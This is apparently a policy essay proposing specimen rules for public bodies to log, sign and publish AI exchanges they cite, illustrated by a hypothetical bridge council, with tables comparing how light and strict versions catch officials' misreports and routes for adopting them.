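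According to Contestability, news coverage of the pilot left several points open, including whether the employee sees the original pages and whether the IRS keeps the summary, its inputs and the version of the tool. The note raises the question of what the IRS must keep but doesn't propose a rule. A reasonable rule would require the IRS to keep the taxpayer's original pages, the summary exactly as the employee saw it, the full prompt, the version of the tool, and a record of which original pages the employee opened. If the IRS kept only the summary, nobody could tell that the summary had left out the employer's letter.

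OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping* has a shorter list for chatbots: the prompt, the answer if staff rely on it, the user, the model version, and the date and time. Including only the answers staff rely on is a weakness. If a leader asks about the bridge ten times and relies only on the answers that suit them, the council could discard the rest.

The prompts need the same protection as the answers. In the Washington state case that the media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes, reporters also found alleged bid-rigging in city workers' exchanges with ChatGPT.

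The council also has to be able to find the exchange later, which Choi lists among the open questions for California agencies. One remedy is to put the exchange's log number on every memo or speech that cites the AI.

### Who signs and who keeps a copy

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) bases its proposal on institutions such as licensing bodies and notaries. Independent authorities each vouch for the facts they can check, and the decision-maker weighs their statements but produces none of them. Each statement applies to one act, so nobody can reuse it for another. For the bridge, the leader could rely on the provider to vouch for the answer, an outside recorder for the number of attempts, and an engineer for the crack measurements.

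In their report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include a principle of auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able, during the task and afterwards, to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. The report is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries.

| Who | Duty under the auditability principle |
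|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Build a log of inputs, commands, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and let users inspect what it did |
| The operator | Adapt the log to its own work, protect it from tampering and use it to respond to incidents |
| Whoever coordinates several agents | Keep their records consistent across organisations |

For the council, the most useful part is the log of rejected plans, which might show that an agent had considered a lorry ban and dropped it. But the log stays with the developer and the operator, and a verifier may have reason to distrust both. The principle doesn't require an outside copy or say who the authorised parties are. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues say that continuous monitoring of an agent must run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reports. A lawmaker could apply the same idea to operators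 by requiring a second party to write a log as well.

Bengio and colleagues also report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website, so the site can detect impersonators. Signing answers is a different task, but a company that already signs its agent's requests could probably do it.

### A specimen rule for the bridge council

The two versions below are illustrations, not proposals from any government. The light version requires the council to keep and publish the exchange:

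1. This rule covers decisions about public safety, decisions about a named person, and spending above £100,000.
2. Anyone who uses an AI to prepare such a decision must use a council account and save every exchange the same day. The council must keep each exchange for at least 90 days.
3. An exchange includes the full prompt, with attachments and any standing instructions from the council or its suppliers. It also includes the complete answer, the model's name and version, the settings and the time.
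4. If anyone speaking for the council says that an AI did or didn't recommend something, the council must publish the relevant exchange within two working days. It must keep the exchange for as long as its records of the decision. It may remove personal details but must mark each gap. For a denial, it must also list the accounts it searched.
5. If the council can't produce the exchange, it must withdraw the statement as publicly as it made it and explain what happened to the record. Deliberately failing to save an exchange, or destroying one, is an offence.

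The strict version adds four clauses:

6. The provider must sign the answer together with the request, the model's version and the time. If the provider doesn't offer signatures, an independent notary or gateway must attest to the exchange.
7. A recorder chosen by the council's auditor must receive a copy of every exchange directly and number it. The copies stay sealed unless the auditor opens them.
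8. When the council publishes an answer, it must say how many times anyone asked an AI about the same decision, and how many answers supported each option.
9. The auditor may inspect every exchange about the decision, and must check a random sample of the council's statements about AI advice each year.

Clause 4 makes the council publish without waiting for a request, because requests can take a long time. EFF sued the US government in March 2026 for records of a Medicare programme that uses AI to assess requests for treatment. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) were still publishing new material in October, including more than 800 pages that month, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. If a request to the council took that long, its lorries would have been crossing the bridge for seven months.

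Under clause 5, if the record is missing, the council must withdraw its statement, but its decision stands. Otherwise, a computer fault could force the council to reopen a bridge it had rightly closed. Withdrawing the statement penalises a leader who wanted the AI's authority or hoped to blame the AI after a collapse. It does little to a leader who deleted a warning and then denied receiving it, because withdrawing the denial doesn't restore the warning. The clause therefore also makes destroying the record an offence.

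The random checks in clause 9 don't have to be frequent. If the auditor checks one statement in five, a leader who misquotes the AI in five statements a year has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them checked.

### Testing the rule against misreports

| Misreport | Light version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Caught unless the council forges an exchange | Caught, because a forged exchange lacks an outside attestation |
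| Alteration | Caught if the saved copy is accurate | Caught |
| Omission | Caught when the council publishes the whole answer | Caught |
| Selection among repeated runs | Missed unless somebody finds the other runs | Caught on council accounts, missed on private ones |
| Slanted question | Visible in the published prompt | Visible, except for the provider's hidden instructions |
| Substituted model | Missed | The provider is on record, but proof needs a separate check |
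| False denial | Caught if the exchange still exists | Caught if the exchange went through the outside recorder |

The light version would be enough to expose the leader in the original example. Within two days of hearing that the AI said to keep the bridge open, the public could read the three sentences the leader left out. To hide them, the leader would have to falsify an official record, which is riskier than quoting selectively because colleagues may have seen the original.

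The strict version mainly adds protection against people willing to take that risk. It also makes selective reporting visible. A leader who needed ten attempts to get the answer they wanted would have to publish that number or break clause 2 by asking on a private phone.

Councils would find it hard to satisfy clause 6 with a signature alone, because no major provider appears to sign its answers. For now, most would need the notary or gateway. An independent gateway could also serve as the recorder in clause 7, so a council might need only one new service.

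The light version is cheap enough to require of every public body. The strict version makes more sense for decisions that could kill someone, imprison them or take away their income, where the motive to falsify a record is also strongest.

### Five ways to adopt the rule

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Can bind every public body and set penalties | Slow to pass and to change |
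| Procurement contract | Reaches the companies that supply the AI | Misses free chatbots and models the council runs itself |
| Records schedule | Needs no new law | Keeps the text but doesn't prove it genuine |
| Court rule | A judge can enforce it directly | Applies only to court cases |
| Technical standard | Lets one tool check another's records | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

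Only a statute could enact the whole specimen rule, because the other routes can't create a new offence. But lawmakers may narrow a duty before they pass it. California's bill on AI-drafted police reports originally required police to keep every draft, but the final law requires them to keep only the first.

Some of the most detailed drafts come from procurement. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, released a draft contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have required AI systems to summarise their intermediate steps, link to their sources, and record which model handled a request and why. That record would have helped a verifier investigate a model substitution, although it would have come from the supplier's own system. Agencies could also have exported their full chat history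 in an open format. But suppliers would have had to delete all government data when a contract ended, unless the government told them otherwise, so an agency that forgot to export its chats could have lost them. The clause did not require signed answers or an outside copy.

After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June, with comments due by 3 August (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). Suppliers would have to disclose every language model they use for a contract and give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). They wouldn't have to reveal model weights or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The draft exempts models built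 into common products such as word processors. If a council adopted the same exemption, its rule might not cover a bridge briefing written with a word processor's AI feature.

Contracts must also specify who keeps which records. Australia's model clauses cover consultants who use AI to prepare work for the government, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) warns that the buyer often controls the data given to the AI, so the seller may struggle to keep the records the clauses require. If a consultant's software answers the bridge question but the council supplies the inspection report, the contract should require the consultant to keep the answer and the council to keep the report.

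A buyer can test a supplier's promises before signing. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends getting a sample of real output records and having an independent verifier check them. The buyer should also ask the supplier to restore the evidence for an answer given before the latest software update. This test matters for a bridge inquiry, which may open two years after the advice, when the software has been updated many times.

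Changing a records schedule may be the quickest way to require proof. The National Archives already suggests that an agency might require staff who handle freedom-of-information requests to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, in case the agency has to defend the search in court. A similar instruction could cover any AI answer an official cites in public, so that staff could not delete it as an intermediary record after the briefing.

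*From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that the New York court system's rules and guidelines, including its 2026 rule, Part 161, tell lawyers to verify an AI's output and to review and certify documents before filing them. They don't explain how. A court could also require lawyers who quote an AI in a filing to attach the complete exchange.

Judges may also be able to demand proof under existing administrative law. US agencies that base regulations on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and methods. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue, in an analysis they call provisional, that an agency using a language model must likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model and checked the results. Otherwise, a court could set the regulation aside as arbitrary. If courts accept this argument, agencies will have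 a strong reason to keep their prompts. But somebody has to sue first, and the argument applies to formal regulations, not to remarks at a press conference.

People can also ask for the information before a regulation is final. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a public comment in which the group Governing for Impact asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI to draft a proposed rule and, if so, which product and prompts it had used. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would make some disclosure routine by adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record of a decision. The dossier would cover matters such as the system's purpose, its training data and whether it advises or decides. It would describe the system in general, so a verifier would still need the specific answer about the bridge.

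Technical standards can make a duty easier to meet, though they can't create one. If every provider signed answers in the same format, the council could change suppliers without changing how journalists check its statements. A lawmaker could start with the light version of the rule and write the strict clauses to take effect once a standard exists.

### Objections and replies

Small bodies would likely spend mostly staff time on complying. Suppose a council has 200 staff who each have 20 exchanges with an AI on each of 250 working days. That makes a million exchanges a year, which at 10 kilobytes each would fit on a cheap 10-gigabyte memory stick. If the council cites an AI 50 times a year and each publication takes an hour, the light version takes 50 hours of work a year. These numbers are assumptions, and long attachments could increase the storage needed. The strict version also needs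 a secure outside recorder, which a small council couldn't easily run or pay for alone. Several councils could share one, or a national audit office could provide it.

Secrecy is a stronger objection in defence and policing. The U.S. Department of Transportation excludes national security systems from its AI policy, and the UNC School of Government notes that North Carolina does not count criminal investigation records as public records. But an agency can keep evidence without publishing it. An armed force could give a cleared inspector sealed copies of its exchanges with AI systems, to compare later with what officials said in public. After the strike on the school in Minab, such an inspector could have checked, without revealing how the military chooses targets, whether Maven or Claude had recommended the site. The public would still have to trust the inspector, so this is weaker than open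 proof, but it is much better than competing statements from anonymous officials.

Staff may also avoid useful tools, or move to private accounts that nobody records. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* says that state employees' work in a personal AI account still creates public records, and that state policy forbids using such accounts for work. This ban is hard to enforce on a private phone. The specimen rule gives staff some reason to comply, because the council can't cite an answer it hasn't saved, and uncited exchanges normally stay private. It would not stop someone who wants the AI's help without mentioning it. A narrow scope should make private accounts less tempting, since staff could still use a chatbot for routine work without creating a formal record.

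A rule that accepted only one provider's signatures could make public bodies dependent on that provider. The provider might then raise its prices or withdraw a model, and the council would have no alternative. Clause 6 reduces this risk by accepting evidence from a notary or gateway as well as a provider's signature. Lawmakers should describe the evidence they want and leave the choice of product open.

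The hardest objection to answer is that a seal may make people trust bad advice more. In Trattner and colleagues' experiment, labels about an image's origin increased trust in the news source, and the Wharton research on "cognitive surrender" found that people followed a model's faulty answers. Neither experiment tested a sealed AI recommendation, so the size of the effect is unknown. A researcher could measure it by showing three groups the same dangerous advice about a bridge. One group would see the plain text, another would see it with a "verified" badge, and the third would see it with the label "These are the model's exact words. Nobody has checked whether the advice is safe." If only the badge made people trust the advice more, the rule could require the longer label and forbid the badge. If the longer label also increased trust, the council should publish its engineer's assessment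 next to the AI's answer.
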